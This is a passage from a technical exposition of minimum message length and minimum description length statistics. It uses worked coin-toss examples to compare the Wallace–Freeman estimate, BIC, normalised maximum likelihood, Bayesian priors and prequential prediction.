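−ln π(θ) + ½ ln |J(θ)| − ln p(x|θ) + (k/2)(1 + ln κₖ).

With several parameters, J is a matrix and |J| is its determinant. The constant κₖ depends on the shape of the grid cells. It is 1/12 for one parameter and 0.0802 for two, where hexagonal cells give a slightly lower value than squares, and it falls towards 0.0585 as k grows. The estimate is the θ that minimises the whole expression.

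Wallace and Freeman use the expected curvature because the receiver doesn't have the data yet. If the spacing depended on the observed tosses, the sender would have to transmit the spacing too, and then the precision of the spacing, and so on. The expected curvature depends only on θ, so the sender and receiver can both compute the grid in advance.

For a coin with a uniform prior, −ln π(θ) is zero and ½ ln J is −½ ln θ − ½ ln(1−θ) plus a constant, which has the same effect as adding half a head and half a tail to the data. Eight heads in ten tosses therefore give an estimate of 8.5/11, or 0.773. On the log-odds scale, the prior density is θ(1−θ) and the Fisher information is nθ(1−θ), so −ln π + ½ ln J is the same as before and the estimate of θ is again 0.773. Any smooth change of scale leaves the estimate unchanged because it multiplies the prior density and √J by the same factor. Their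 ratio is proportional to the prior probability of one grid cell, which doesn't depend on the scale.

The message for these ten tosses takes 1.12 bits to state θ, 7.25 bits for the tosses under θ = 0.773 and 0.72 bits for rounding, or 9.10 bits in all. The marginal likelihood of the tosses is 1/495, or 8.95 bits, so rounding the parameter and sending it separately adds only 0.14 bits.

The estimate also converges quickly on the maximum likelihood value. Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator*, show that in well-behaved models the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n. With 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimate is 0.7997 and the maximum likelihood value is 0.8.

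Strict MML, the ideal that this formula approximates, uses a finite codebook. Before seeing any data, the sender and receiver divide all possible data sets into groups and give each group one estimate. An estimate's codeword has length −log₂ of its group's total probability under the prior, so large groups have short codewords, but their estimates fit some members badly. The best division minimises the expected length of the whole message. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) works this out for the number of heads in ten tosses. The best groups are 0, 1 to 4, 5 to 9, and 10, with estimates of 0, 0.25, 0.70 and 1. The expected message length is 3.65 bits, against 5.01 for a single group and 4.92 for one group per count. (The paper prints 9.84 for the last figure, which is twice what its own formula gives.) Five heads and eight heads both give an estimate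 of 0.70. By symmetry, the mirror-image codebook is equally short, and it gives 0.75 for eight heads. Finding the best division is NP-complete in general, so strict MML remains mostly a theoretical standard. In the coin problem, the Wallace–Freeman length is within 0.1 bits of the strict MML length on average for five or more tosses.

The formula needs a log-likelihood with a smooth, rounded peak, and some models don't have one. Wallace and Dowe's *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* considers measurements drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 whose centre is unknown. Every centre that could have produced the data fits them equally well, so there is no curvature to measure. If the sample spans 0.9, the centre lies in a stretch of width 0.1, and if it spans 0.5, the stretch is 0.5 wide. Wallace and Dowe send the span first, which gives no information about where the centre is, and then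 state the centre to the precision that the span allows. The resulting code is exactly as long as the one based on the marginal likelihood.

Neural networks break the assumption in another way, because many changes to their weights leave the output unchanged and the determinant |J| can be zero. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a network depends on the precision its designer picks for the weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives a two-part code for such models in which the learning coefficient replaces k/2. This coefficient equals k/2 in ordinary models and can be much smaller in networks.

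### Is MDL the same as BIC?

Gideon Schwarz arrived at the penalty (k/2) log n in 1978 without any codes. He approximated the marginal likelihood. With plenty of data, nearly all of that average comes from a narrow peak around the best-fitting θ. For one parameter the peak has a width of about √(2π/J), and the average is roughly

π(θ) × p(x|θ) × √(2π/J).

Minus the logarithm of this is the Wallace–Freeman length with −½ ln 2π in place of ½(1 − ln 12). The difference is 0.18 nats, or a quarter of a bit, which is the price of sending a rounded parameter. Wallace (1996), in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators*, derives this figure for the mean of a normal distribution with known variance and a flat prior. For a coin tossed 1,000 times, Wallace and Dowe put the average excess at 0.175 nats, and at less than 1.14 nats for every possible number of heads. (With bits-back coding, the sender can recover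 the loss by using the choice of θ to carry other data.)

Keeping only the terms that grow with n leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

−ln p(x|θ̂) + (k/2) ln n,

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. Rissanen's two-part code of 1978 has the same leading terms, and he himself used the phrase "MDL criterion" for this expression. Grünwald cites a well-known textbook on model selection that calls Rissanen's result equivalent to BIC, and says that this is wrong.

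The terms that BIC drops can decide a comparison between models. *Minimum message length inference of the Poisson and geometric models* (Wong, Makalic and Schmidt, 2018) studies two models of counts, such as the number of calls per hour. Each model has one parameter, so their BIC penalties are equal and BIC favours the one with the higher likelihood. But counts from a geometric distribution are more spread out than Poisson counts with the same mean, so they give a less precise estimate of the mean μ. The Fisher information about μ is n/μ for the Poisson model and n/(μ(1+μ)) for the geometric. If the mean is 3 and both models have the same prior on it, the Wallace–Freeman penalty for the Poisson is larger by ½ log₂ 4, or one bit, at every sample size.

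The penalty for a parameter also depends on its value. Foster and Stine (1999), in *Local Asymptotics and the Minimum Description Length*, show that ½ log n overstates the number of bits needed for a parameter close to zero. A code can represent a parameter as a number of standard errors from zero, and a small number needs few bits however large n is. The code length approaches ½ log n only when the parameter is many standard errors from zero. With such a code, adding a parameter shortens the description once its estimate is about two standard errors from zero, much as in a conventional significance test. BIC requires √(ln n) standard errors, which is 2.1 for a hundred observations and 3.7 for a million. Which threshold is better depends on the purpose. A useless parameter passes the two-standard-error test about one time in twenty even with unlimited data, while BIC eventually excludes it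 but misses more small, real effects.

BIC is least accurate for models with many parameters. Grünwald reports Foster and Stine's later observation that the BIC approximation holds only if the number of parameters k stays fixed while the sample size n grows. As k approaches n, each extra parameter adds much less than ½ log n. Suppose 1,000 measurements with known variance come in 500 pairs, and each pair has its own mean. Each mean is estimated from two measurements, so sample size adds only ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, to its code length. BIC adds ½ log₂ 1,000, or 4.98 bits, as if all 1,000 measurements were used to estimate each mean. For all 500 means, the excess is about 2,240 bits, enough to reject the model even if the pair means differ considerably.

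*An Information Theoretic Comparison of Model Selection Criteria* (Foster and Stine, 1997) shows that BIC, Akaike's criterion and several others each correspond to a particular code for the parameters. Using BIC's penalty of (k/2) log n therefore means choosing one of these codes.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that the shifting peak is a problem only for MAP estimation, which picks a single value of θ, and not for Bayesian inference in general. The posterior is a distribution, and the probabilities it gives to intervals don't depend on the scale. After eight heads in ten tosses, θ lies between 0.7 and 0.8 with probability 0.30. In log odds the same interval runs from 0.85 to 1.39 and still has probability 0.30. Comparing models doesn't require a single value of θ either, since the marginal likelihood averages over all of them.

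When someone needs a single number, the Bayesian states a loss function, which measures how bad it is to report one value when another is true, and reports the value with the smallest expected loss. The table compares estimates from eight heads in ten tosses, all using the same uniform prior on θ and converted back to probabilities of heads.

| Estimate | Calculated in θ | Calculated in log odds |
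|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| MAP | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Posterior mean | 0.750 | 0.772 |
| Posterior median | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Wallace–Freeman | 0.773 | 0.773 |

The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, and it changes with the scale too. A good Bayesian answer is that choosing a scale for squared error means choosing which errors matter. For example, reporting 0.98 for a coin with θ = 0.99 is a small error in θ but a fairly large one in log odds. If the loss is the number of bits wasted by encoding the next toss with the wrong coin, the answer is 0.75 on any scale, because that loss doesn't depend on how we parameterise the coins.

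A MAP estimate treats every error outside a tiny window as equally bad, and a window of fixed width in θ doesn't have a fixed width in log odds. The Wallace–Freeman estimate for a single parameter follows the same rule but measures the window in standard errors. Lanterman observes that Wallace's method produces Bayesian estimates without an explicit cost function. The code implies one, but a Bayesian can choose another.

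Wallace's defence of the choice starts without codes, from an estimator that reports a value drawn at random from the posterior. No even-handed test that uses only the data, the prior and the two values being compared will favour the true parameter over this random draw on average. Wallace shows that strict MML comes close to the same property when applied jointly to a long series of separate problems. However, the random draw has about twice the variance of the posterior mean when the prior varies slowly, so someone who cares about squared error should report the mean.

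Averaging isn't always possible, though. Grünwald gives the example of a biologist who wants to find the evolutionary tree of a group of species. A posterior spread over many different trees is hard to interpret, and trees have no mean. The posterior mean also fails when the candidate models have different parameters. In these cases Grünwald regards MML as a theoretically sound way for a Bayesian to pick one hypothesis.

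Gelman (2005), a Bayesian statistician, goes further and questions how much anyone needs a penalty for parameters. He considers criteria such as minimum description length particularly relevant to models fitted by optimisation, such as least squares or maximum likelihood. A hierarchical model treats its many parameters as draws from a distribution that it also estimates. For the 500 pairs, it would estimate how much the means vary and pull each one towards the others accordingly, so 500 means need not lead to overfitting. This removes the need to count parameters, but the model still gives the data a marginal likelihood, and hence a code length, without rounding any parameter.

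## One code for a whole family of distributions

Encoding eight heads in ten tosses took 9.10 bits with the Wallace–Freeman code, which first encodes a value of θ, and 8.95 bits with the marginal likelihood, which doesn't. Modern MDL also leaves out the parameter value. For each model, such as the family of all possible coins, it encodes the data in one piece using a single distribution over whole data sets, called a *universal distribution*. Grünwald and Roos then pick the model with the shortest code, also counting the bits needed to name the model if the list of models is long.

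Scoring a family by its best member would nearly always favor the largest family, because adding distributions can only improve the best fit. A universal distribution avoids this because its probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to one, so giving more to some means giving less to others. MacKay makes the same argument against the cubic formula, using the marginal likelihood as the distribution. But Grünwald and Roos observe that the argument does not require the distribution to be an average over a prior.

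If each model's universal distribution is its marginal likelihood and all models have equal weight, MDL is the same as the standard Bayesian method of comparing models by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods (the Bayes factor). MDL also allows other codes, such as two-part codes and codes built from successive predictions, so it needs a standard for deciding which distribution best represents a family.

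### Regret

Before the data arrive, nobody knows which member of a family will fit them best. The *regret* of a code on a data set x is the number of extra bits it uses compared with that member, chosen in hindsight:

regret(q, x) = −log₂ q(x) + log₂ p(x | θ̂(x)).

Here q is the code's distribution and θ̂(x) is the maximum likelihood value of θ for x.

Take the family of all coins and two tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best coin for 00 never lands heads and gives 00 a probability of 1. The best coin for 01 is the fair one, which gives it 1/4. The maximised likelihoods of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are therefore 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1. A code with no regret on any sequence would need these numbers as its probabilities, but they sum to 5/2, and the Kraft inequality allows no more than 1.

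Dividing each number by 5/2 gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which do add up to one. This is the *normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) distribution:

NML(x) = p(x | θ̂(x)) / C,

where C is the sum of p(y | θ̂(y)) over every possible data set y of the same size. Dividing by C adds log₂ C bits to every code length, so the regret is the same on every data set. For two tosses it is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits.

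No distribution has a smaller worst-case regret than NML. Any other distribution must give some data set less probability than NML does, because the probabilities in each distribution can't sum to more than one, and its regret on that data set exceeds log₂ C. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov posed and solved the problem of minimizing worst-case regret in 1987. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, call log₂ C the *parametric complexity* of the family.

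The table compares NML with two Bayesian codes and a two-part code. The *Jeffreys prior* has a density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a coin this is 1/√(θ(1−θ)), so coins that nearly always land the same way get extra weight. The two-part code uses log₂ 3 bits to specify one of the coins θ = 0, 1/2 or 1, then encodes the tosses. The sequence 11 has the same values as 00, and 10 has the same values as 01.

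| Code | Probability of 00 | Regret on 00 | Probability of 01 | Regret on 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NML | 0.400 | 1.32 | 0.100 | 1.32 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.167 | 0.58 |
| Two-part | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.083 | 1.58 |

The two-part code also has equal regret on every sequence, but its regret is 0.26 bits higher than NML's because it reserves probability for messages that nobody would send. For example, "fair coin, then 00" is a valid message, but the sender can describe 00 more briefly by naming the coin that never lands heads. Removing the unused messages and sharing their probability among the others in proportion gives exactly NML.

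The Bayesian codes do better than NML on 01 and worse on 00. Barron and colleagues show that the marginal likelihood under a given prior has the smallest regret when averaged over coins drawn from that prior. For example, if θ is drawn from a uniform distribution, the uniform-prior code has an average regret of 1.25 bits, against 1.32 for NML. If the coin has two heads, however, the uniform-prior code's regret is always 1.58 bits. Barron and colleagues also consider the worst case over coins instead of over sequences, averaging the regret over the tosses each coin would produce. The code that minimizes this worst-case regret is always a Bayesian mixture, under the prior for which the smallest achievable average regret is largest.

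C also measures how many members of the family one can distinguish using the data. With two tosses, the best-fitting coin is always θ = 0, 1/2 or 1, and C is the sum of the probabilities that each of these coins produces a sequence it fits best. That probability is 1 for θ = 0 and θ = 1. It is 1/2 for the fair coin, because half the time the fair coin produces 00 or 11, which another coin fits better. C is therefore 2.5. With a hundred tosses C is 13.2, so one can in effect distinguish about thirteen of the infinitely many coins in the family.

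The choice of universal distribution can reverse a close comparison. For six heads in eight tosses, the family of all coins with a uniform prior needs slightly less than the fair coin's 8 bits. The family needs 8.37 bits with the Jeffreys prior and 8.58 with NML, so the fair coin's code is shorter than either. The largest gap, 0.58 bits, corresponds to odds of only 1.5 to 1, so eight tosses are too few to decide between the fair coin and the family with any of these three codes.

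### Priors that change with the number of tosses

NML depends on how much data the sender plans to encode. With three tosses, the sequences 000 and 111 have maximised likelihoods of 1, and the other six have (1/3)(2/3)², or 4/27. The normaliser C is therefore 78/27, or 2.89. NML gives 000 a probability of 0.346 and 001 a probability of 0.051, so the chance that the sequence starts with 00 is 0.397. With only two tosses planned, the probability of 00 is 0.4.

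No fixed prior could produce both numbers. For any single coin, the probability of getting 00 on the first two tosses doesn't depend on whether the coin is tossed again, and the same is true of an average over coins with fixed weights. To match NML, a Bayesian would have to change the prior with the planned number of tosses, known as the *horizon*. For two tosses, weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on θ = 0, 1/2 and 1 reproduce NML exactly. For three tosses, the weights have to be 0.295, 0.410 and 0.295. Few Bayesians would accept a planned extra toss as a reason to change their opinion of the coin.

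The dependence also causes practical problems. Someone encoding a stream of data may not know when it will end. Even with a known horizon, computing the probability of the first few items directly requires summing over every possible continuation.

Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, use matching weights to shorten that calculation. The probability of a sequence of n tosses depends only on the number of heads, which has n + 1 possible values, so solving n + 1 linear equations gives weights on n + 1 different coins that reproduce NML. The probability of any partial sequence is then a weighted sum with one term for each coin. The same method works for any family whose data have a summary of this kind with finitely many values, provided that enough of its members give linearly independent distributions of the summary.

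Some of these weights can be negative. With evenly spaced coins, negative weights appear from ten tosses onwards and become very large as the number of tosses grows. For coins, Barron and colleagues avoided negative weights by choosing both the coins and the weights. In tests with up to 500 tosses, the resulting priors matched NML to within 0.1 per cent in the worst case.

In other families, no ordinary prior gives the NML distribution. They give an example with three possible outcomes and three hypotheses, whose probabilities for the outcomes are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The largest probability that any hypothesis gives to each outcome is 1/2, so NML gives each outcome 1/3. But every hypothesis gives the middle outcome at least 3/7, and an average with positive weights can't go below that. The only weights that give each outcome 1/3 are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. The ordinary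 prior with the smallest worst-case regret puts all its weight on the third hypothesis, and that regret is 0.81 bits, compared with 0.58 for NML.

The negative weights aren't probabilities of anything observable. The mixture still gives every possible data set a non-negative probability, so it defines a valid code, but it can't be interpreted as an average over someone's beliefs about the hypotheses.

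### Agreement with the Jeffreys prior

With plenty of data, a single prior comes close to NML. Let w(θ) be the prior density and I(θ) the Fisher information in one observation, so that J = nI(θ). By Schwarz's approximation to the marginal likelihood, the regret of the Bayesian code in natural logarithms is about

½ ln(n/2π) + ln[√I(θ̂) / w(θ̂)].

Only the ratio in the last term depends on the data. The Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to √I, makes this ratio constant, so the regret is the same for nearly all data sets, as it is with NML. This prior also gives every cell of the Wallace–Freeman grid the same prior probability, because the cell widths are proportional to 1/√J.

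Dividing √I by its integral over θ turns it into a proper density, and the integral then appears in the regret. For a family with k parameters the result is

ln C ≈ (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ,

and the error shrinks to zero as n grows. Rissanen (1996), in *Fisher information and stochastic complexity*, reached this sharper code length by removing a redundancy from the earlier two-part codes, and showed that the maximum-likelihood code gives the same length.

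For the coin the integral is π, so C is about √(πn/2). The exact sums show how good the approximation is.

| Tosses | Exact log₂ C | Approximate log₂ C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 3.65 |
| 1,000 | 5.33 | 5.31 |

(Grünwald and Roos print the formula without the logarithm in front of the integral. That version would give 6.53 bits for a hundred tosses.)

The integral is among the terms that BIC drops, and it can differ between families with the same number of parameters.

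The agreement between NML and the Jeffreys prior breaks down for extreme data. After a hundred tosses with no heads, the Jeffreys code has a regret of 4.15 bits, against 3.72 for NML, and the gap grows towards half a bit with more tosses. Grünwald and Roos cite a 2015 result by Watanabe and Roos showing that no strategy can reach the smallest worst-case regret for such families, even in the limit, if it ignores the horizon n, the total number of outcomes. The Jeffreys prior is equivalent to having already seen half a head and half a tail. Watanabe and Roos propose a prior that changes slightly with n. It uses ½ − (ln 2)/(2 ln n) of each, or 0.45 for a thousand tosses, which moves some weight towards coins that always land the same way.

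The *exponential families* include the Bernoulli, normal and Poisson distributions. Outside this class, the curvature of the likelihood on the observed data can differ from the Fisher information, which is an expected curvature. Barron and colleagues note that the Jeffreys prior then fails on some data sequences. One known remedy is to enlarge the family slightly and use a Bayesian mixture over the enlarged family.

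### Infinite complexity and luckiness functions

For many common models C is infinite. Suppose a hundred measurements come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ. The best-fitting θ is the average of the measurements, and every average adds the same amount to C. If the average can be any real number, the total is infinite.

One solution is to restrict θ to a range. The complexity is 6.3 bits for the range −10 to 10 and 13.0 bits for −1,000 to 1,000. The wider range therefore adds 6.6 bits to the model's code length, even if the measurements all lie near zero. Grünwald and Roos find this unsatisfactory because it is unclear where the boundaries should go. They say the problem affects just about every parametric model with unbounded outcomes.

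Their alternative is a *luckiness function* v(θ), which gives each member of the family a non-negative number. It enters both the numerator and the normaliser:

NML_v(x) = max over θ of [p(x | θ) v(θ)] / C_v.

Here C_v is the sum or integral of the numerator over all possible data sets. C_v has to be finite, but v doesn't have to add up to one or even have a finite total. Setting v = 1 everywhere gives ordinary NML.

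For the normal mean, let v(θ) = exp(−θ²/200), which is largest at zero and falls off over a distance of about 10. C_v is then √10,001, or about 100. The regret is 6.6 bits if the measurements average 0, 7.4 bits if they average 10, and 24.7 bits if they average 50. A user of this function is lucky if the average is near zero, and can hope for that without believing it will happen. The code lengths here are exactly those of a Bayesian whose prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

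The first few observations can also supply the luckiness function. One sets aside m of them, lets v(θ) be the probability that θ gives them, and applies NML to the rest. The value of θ that maximises p × v is the maximum likelihood estimate from all the data. Bayesians do something similar with *improper* priors, which integrate to infinity. A flat prior over all real numbers can't give a marginal likelihood for the first measurement, but the posterior after that measurement is an ordinary distribution, which can give one for the rest.

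In general, Grünwald and Roos define the MDL estimate as the θ that maximises p(x | θ) v(θ). This has the same form as a MAP estimate with v as the prior, but v assigns a value to each distribution and is not a density over θ, so the estimate doesn't depend on the scale used for θ.

In large samples, a prior density w corresponds to the luckiness function w/√I, not w. The Wallace–Freeman estimate maximises the likelihood times this ratio, so it is also an MDL estimate. For a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads θ, the ratio is √(θ(1−θ)), so the estimate adds half a head and half a tail to the observed counts. For the Jeffreys prior, the ratio is constant, so the Wallace–Freeman estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate.

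### When the two codes match exactly

The normal mean is also one of the rare cases in which NML and a Bayesian code with the Jeffreys prior agree at every sample size. As a function of θ, the likelihood of n measurements with variance 1 is a bell curve whose area is √(2π/n) times its height, whatever the measurements are. The Jeffreys prior for this family is flat, so the Bayesian code uses the area, while NML uses the height. Both are conditioned on the first measurement so that their totals are finite, and normalizing then cancels the constant factor, which makes the two distributions identical.

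*Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) determines how common this is among exponential families with one parameter. It uses an earlier result that NML after some initial data is independent of the horizon exactly when it coincides with the Bayesian code under the Jeffreys prior. The two coincide only if a weighted area under the likelihood, divided by the likelihood's maximum, is the same for every possible best-fitting parameter.

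Only three kinds of family have this property: the normal distribution with known variance, the gamma distribution with known shape, and the Tweedie distribution of order 3/2, which describes the sum of a random number of exponentially distributed amounts. Smooth one-to-one transformations of the data preserve the property, so the Pareto and Rayleigh distributions also have it. The Bernoulli and Poisson families do not have it.

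The proof first derives a condition on how a distribution's spread changes with its mean, then uses a seventh-order expansion to rule out the remaining candidates.

In all three families the ordinary C is infinite, so the match exists only after setting aside some initial data. NML therefore depends on the horizon for every one-parameter exponential family with a finite C, as it did with the coin. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for all models.

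### Scoring Bayesian networks

Researchers have compared NML-type codes with a popular Bayesian method for learning *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from its parents, the variables that directly affect its probabilities. Each variable has a separate probability table for each combination of its parents' values. A program that learns the diagram from data needs a score to decide which arrows to keep.

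The usual Bayesian choice is the BDeu score ("Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform"), which is a marginal likelihood. Its prior acts like α imaginary earlier observations, shared equally among all the cells of a variable's tables. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents has eight tables and sixteen cells. With α = 1 each cell gets 1/16 of an imaginary observation, and with α = 16 each gets one.

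This setting matters a lot when each combination of parents occurs only a few times. Suppose each of the eight combinations occurs twice. The table shows how many bits it takes to encode the two observed values for one combination.

| Code | The two values agree | The two values differ |
|---|---|---|
| BDeu, α = 1 | 1.08 | 5.17 |
| BDeu, α = 16 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| NML | 1.32 | 3.32 |

Changing α from 1 to 16 shortens the code for this variable by 20.7 bits if the values differ in all eight combinations, and lengthens it by 4 bits if they agree in all eight. NML has no parameter like α to choose.

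Silander and colleagues introduced a factorized NML score in 2010, which applies NML separately to each table, as in the last row. The score for a network is a sum over its variables, so a program searching through possible diagrams can recalculate only the parts it has changed. An algorithm can also compute the normaliser in time proportional to the number of observations.

Grünwald and Roos review tests of this score and related ones on simulated and real data. BDeu failed when its prior poorly matched the process that generated the data. The NML-type scores stayed very close to the Bayesian score with a prior adapted to the data, without anyone having to choose that prior. Tests on a type of Markov chain used to model protein binding sites on DNA gave a similar result. NML-type scores led to small models that predicted well, while the Bayesian scores depended on the prior's settings.

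Grünwald and Roos also cite Suzuki's 2016 finding that BDeu can overfit severely when some variables completely determine another in the sample. This may be because each added parent splits the imaginary observations among more cells, which shortens the code for values that always agree.

In his encyclopedia entry, Roos says there is strong evidence that codes with good worst-case regret select models robustly, but that the evidence is empirical and the theory still needs better tools. He helped to devise the factorized score, so he is partly describing his own work.

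Silander and colleagues found that a Bayesian score with the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an imaginary observation to every cell, comes very close to the factorized NML score and is more robust than BDeu. The tests are therefore evidence against BDeu's way of spreading its prior, but not against marginal likelihoods in general.

BDeu spreads its prior in this way so that diagrams encoding the same independence relations among the variables always get equal scores. The Bayesian score with half an observation per cell and the factorized NML score can give such diagrams different scores. In 2018 Silander and colleagues proposed a quotient NML score that always gives them equal scores. For each variable, it divides the NML probability of the variable together with its parents by the NML probability of the parents alone. Like the factorized score, it has no prior setting to choose.

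## Choosing one hypothesis or predicting with all of them

Two people who use the same priors and likelihoods agree on which hypothesis is best, but they can still predict the next observation differently. One may predict from the best hypothesis alone, while the other averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

For Vitányi and Li's coin, the most probable hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, and the posterior average puts it at 4/9. The two forecasts can be compared by their *log loss*, which is −log₂ p bits when a forecast gave probability p to the outcome that occurred. Under the posterior, the expected log loss per toss is 0.991 bits for a forecast of 4/9 and 1.029 bits for a forecast of 1/3. The most probable hypothesis therefore does worse here than ignoring the evidence and forecasting 1/2, which has a log loss of exactly 1 bit.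 It does well if the coin's chance of heads really is 1/3, but there is one chance in three that the true figure is 2/3, and then its expected log loss is 1.25 bits per toss.

With the three coins of the earlier example, predicting from the best one (0.75) instead of the average (0.763) takes only about 0.0006 more bits per toss, because the other two coins, at 0.5 and 0.9, shift the average in opposite directions and nearly cancel. With a different posterior, the two methods could lead to opposite bets. If a coin with heads-probability 0.9 has posterior 0.4, and coins with heads-probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 have posterior 0.3 each, the best hypothesis strongly favours heads, but the average chance of heads is only 0.45.

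### The extra bit

Averaging over the coins also gives a shorter code. For eight heads and two tails, the three products of prior and likelihood add up to 0.003129, the average probability of the tosses. A one-part code based on this probability needs −log₂ 0.003129 = 8.32 bits, while the best two-part code, which names the 0.75 coin and then encodes the tosses, needs 9.32 bits.

The difference of one bit is exactly −log₂ of the 0.75 coin's posterior, which is 0.50. This holds for any list of hypotheses. The two-part length is −log₂ [P(H) × P(D|H)] and the one-part length is −log₂ P(D), so subtracting gives

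−log₂ [P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D)] = −log₂ P(H|D).

If the best hypothesis has posterior 0.99, the two-part code is only 0.014 bits longer. If the posterior is spread evenly over a thousand hypotheses, it is 9.97 bits longer. The two-part code again wastes room on messages that nobody would send, here the ones that name a worse coin. (Bits-back coding can recover the loss.)

The one-part code doesn't specify which coin was tossed, but a receiver who knows the priors can compute the full posterior over the coins from the decoded tosses, so leaving out the coin loses no information.

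### Code length as accumulated prediction error

A gap of one bit over ten tosses may not seem like much. To see what selection costs a forecaster who has to predict every item in turn, we need a link between code lengths and successive predictions. By the rule for conditional probability, any distribution over sequences factors into predictions of each item from the items before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

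Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the code length of the whole sequence equals the forecaster's total log loss. This holds for every sequence, not just on average.

The identity also works in reverse. Any procedure that uses past items to give probabilities for the next one also assigns each whole sequence a probability, the product of the probabilities it gives to the items in that sequence. Because the probabilities for each next item sum to one, these products sum to one over all sequences of a given length. They therefore form a distribution, and by the Kraft inequality a distribution has a code. A weather forecaster thus defines a code for the weather, even if nobody else understands the forecaster's methods. Grünwald and Roos credit this idea to Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid, who both published it in 1984. Dawid called the approach "prequential",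 combining "predictive" and "sequential".

The coin family with a uniform prior shows how it works. After h heads in m tosses, this prior gives the next toss a heads-probability of (h+1)/(m+2). If six heads come first and then two tails, the successive probabilities are

1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7, 1/8 and 2/9.

Their product is 1/252, the marginal likelihood found earlier by integration, and the losses add up to 7.98 bits. If the tails come first, the individual losses change but the total is the same.

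A model's marginal likelihood measures how well it predicts the data one item at a time, using only the earlier items for each prediction. A flexible model is therefore penalized for its flexibility even though nobody adds a penalty term. The first few items leave its parameters uncertain, so its early predictions are poor, and these lower its marginal likelihood.

A forecaster can use the identity without being Bayesian, by estimating the parameter from past data, predicting the next item with that estimate, and then updating it. The estimate needs smoothing, because after a single head the maximum likelihood estimate gives tails probability zero, and a tail on the next toss would take infinitely many bits to encode. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives the same predictions as the Jeffreys prior. Grünwald and Roos note that exact matches like this are special to coins and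 dice with any number of sides; for other models the smoothed and Bayesian forecasts can usually be made close but not identical.

Leave-one-out cross-validation also scores models by prediction, but it predicts each item from all the others, including later ones. To use it, a weather office would have to forecast today's rain using tomorrow's pressure readings, which its programs may be unable to do. The prequential score uses only forecasts that someone could have made at the time.

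### How much worse can selection predict?

Marcus Hutter and Jan Poland studied forecasters who choose a hypothesis again at every step, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* and a longer version, *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005). They assume a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses, each with a positive prior weight, one of which generated the data. The data items come from a finite alphabet and may depend on one another in any way.

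*Static* MDL finds the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description of the data so far and predicts with it. For each possible next symbol, *dynamic* MDL finds the shortest description of the data followed by that symbol. It then turns the lengths into scores and rescales the scores to sum to one. Because Poland and Hutter allow any prior weights, they acknowledge that "MAP" would be a more precise name for their estimator. A Bayesian who predicts from the MAP hypothesis is therefore using static MDL.

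The error at each step is the sum, over all symbols, of the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over the data the true hypothesis could produce. The table gives upper limits on the total error over infinitely many steps, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

| Method | Limit on total error | Limit if w = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | ln(1/w) | 6.9 |
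| Dynamic MDL | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,007 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 21,000 |

All three totals are finite, so with probability one all three methods eventually predict as well as the true hypothesis. But if naming that hypothesis takes K bits, the limit on the total is 0.69K for the average, while the limits for selection grow as 2^K.

The first limit follows from the prequential identity. The average includes the true hypothesis with weight w, so it gives any data at least w times their true probability. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w). At each step the squared error is no larger than the expected extra log loss, so the expected total of the squared errors is also at most ln(1/w).

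The same argument doesn't work for selection. The score of the best hypothesis is also at least w times the true probability, but the best scores don't form a probability distribution, and the identity holds only for distributions. Poland and Hutter give an example of the resulting loss. Suppose a device prints 1 forever, and there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is true. Under the other 999, the device prints some number of 1s, from 0 to 998 and different for each hypothesis, and then prints 0 forever. At each of the first 999 steps, there is a hypothesis consistent with the data under which the next symbol is 1 and another under which it is 0, and both descriptions take 9.97 bits. Dynamic MDL therefore gives each symbol probability 1/2 at each of these steps. It loses one bit per step, or 999 bits in all, and its total squared error is 499.5.

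The Bayesian average gives a high probability to the prediction that nearly all the surviving hypotheses share. At the start, it gives 0 a probability of 1/1,000, because only one hypothesis in a thousand has the device printing 0 first. Its total log loss is 9.97 bits and its total squared error is about 1.3. Selecting one hypothesis ignores how many hypotheses make each prediction, which is the only evidence available in this example.

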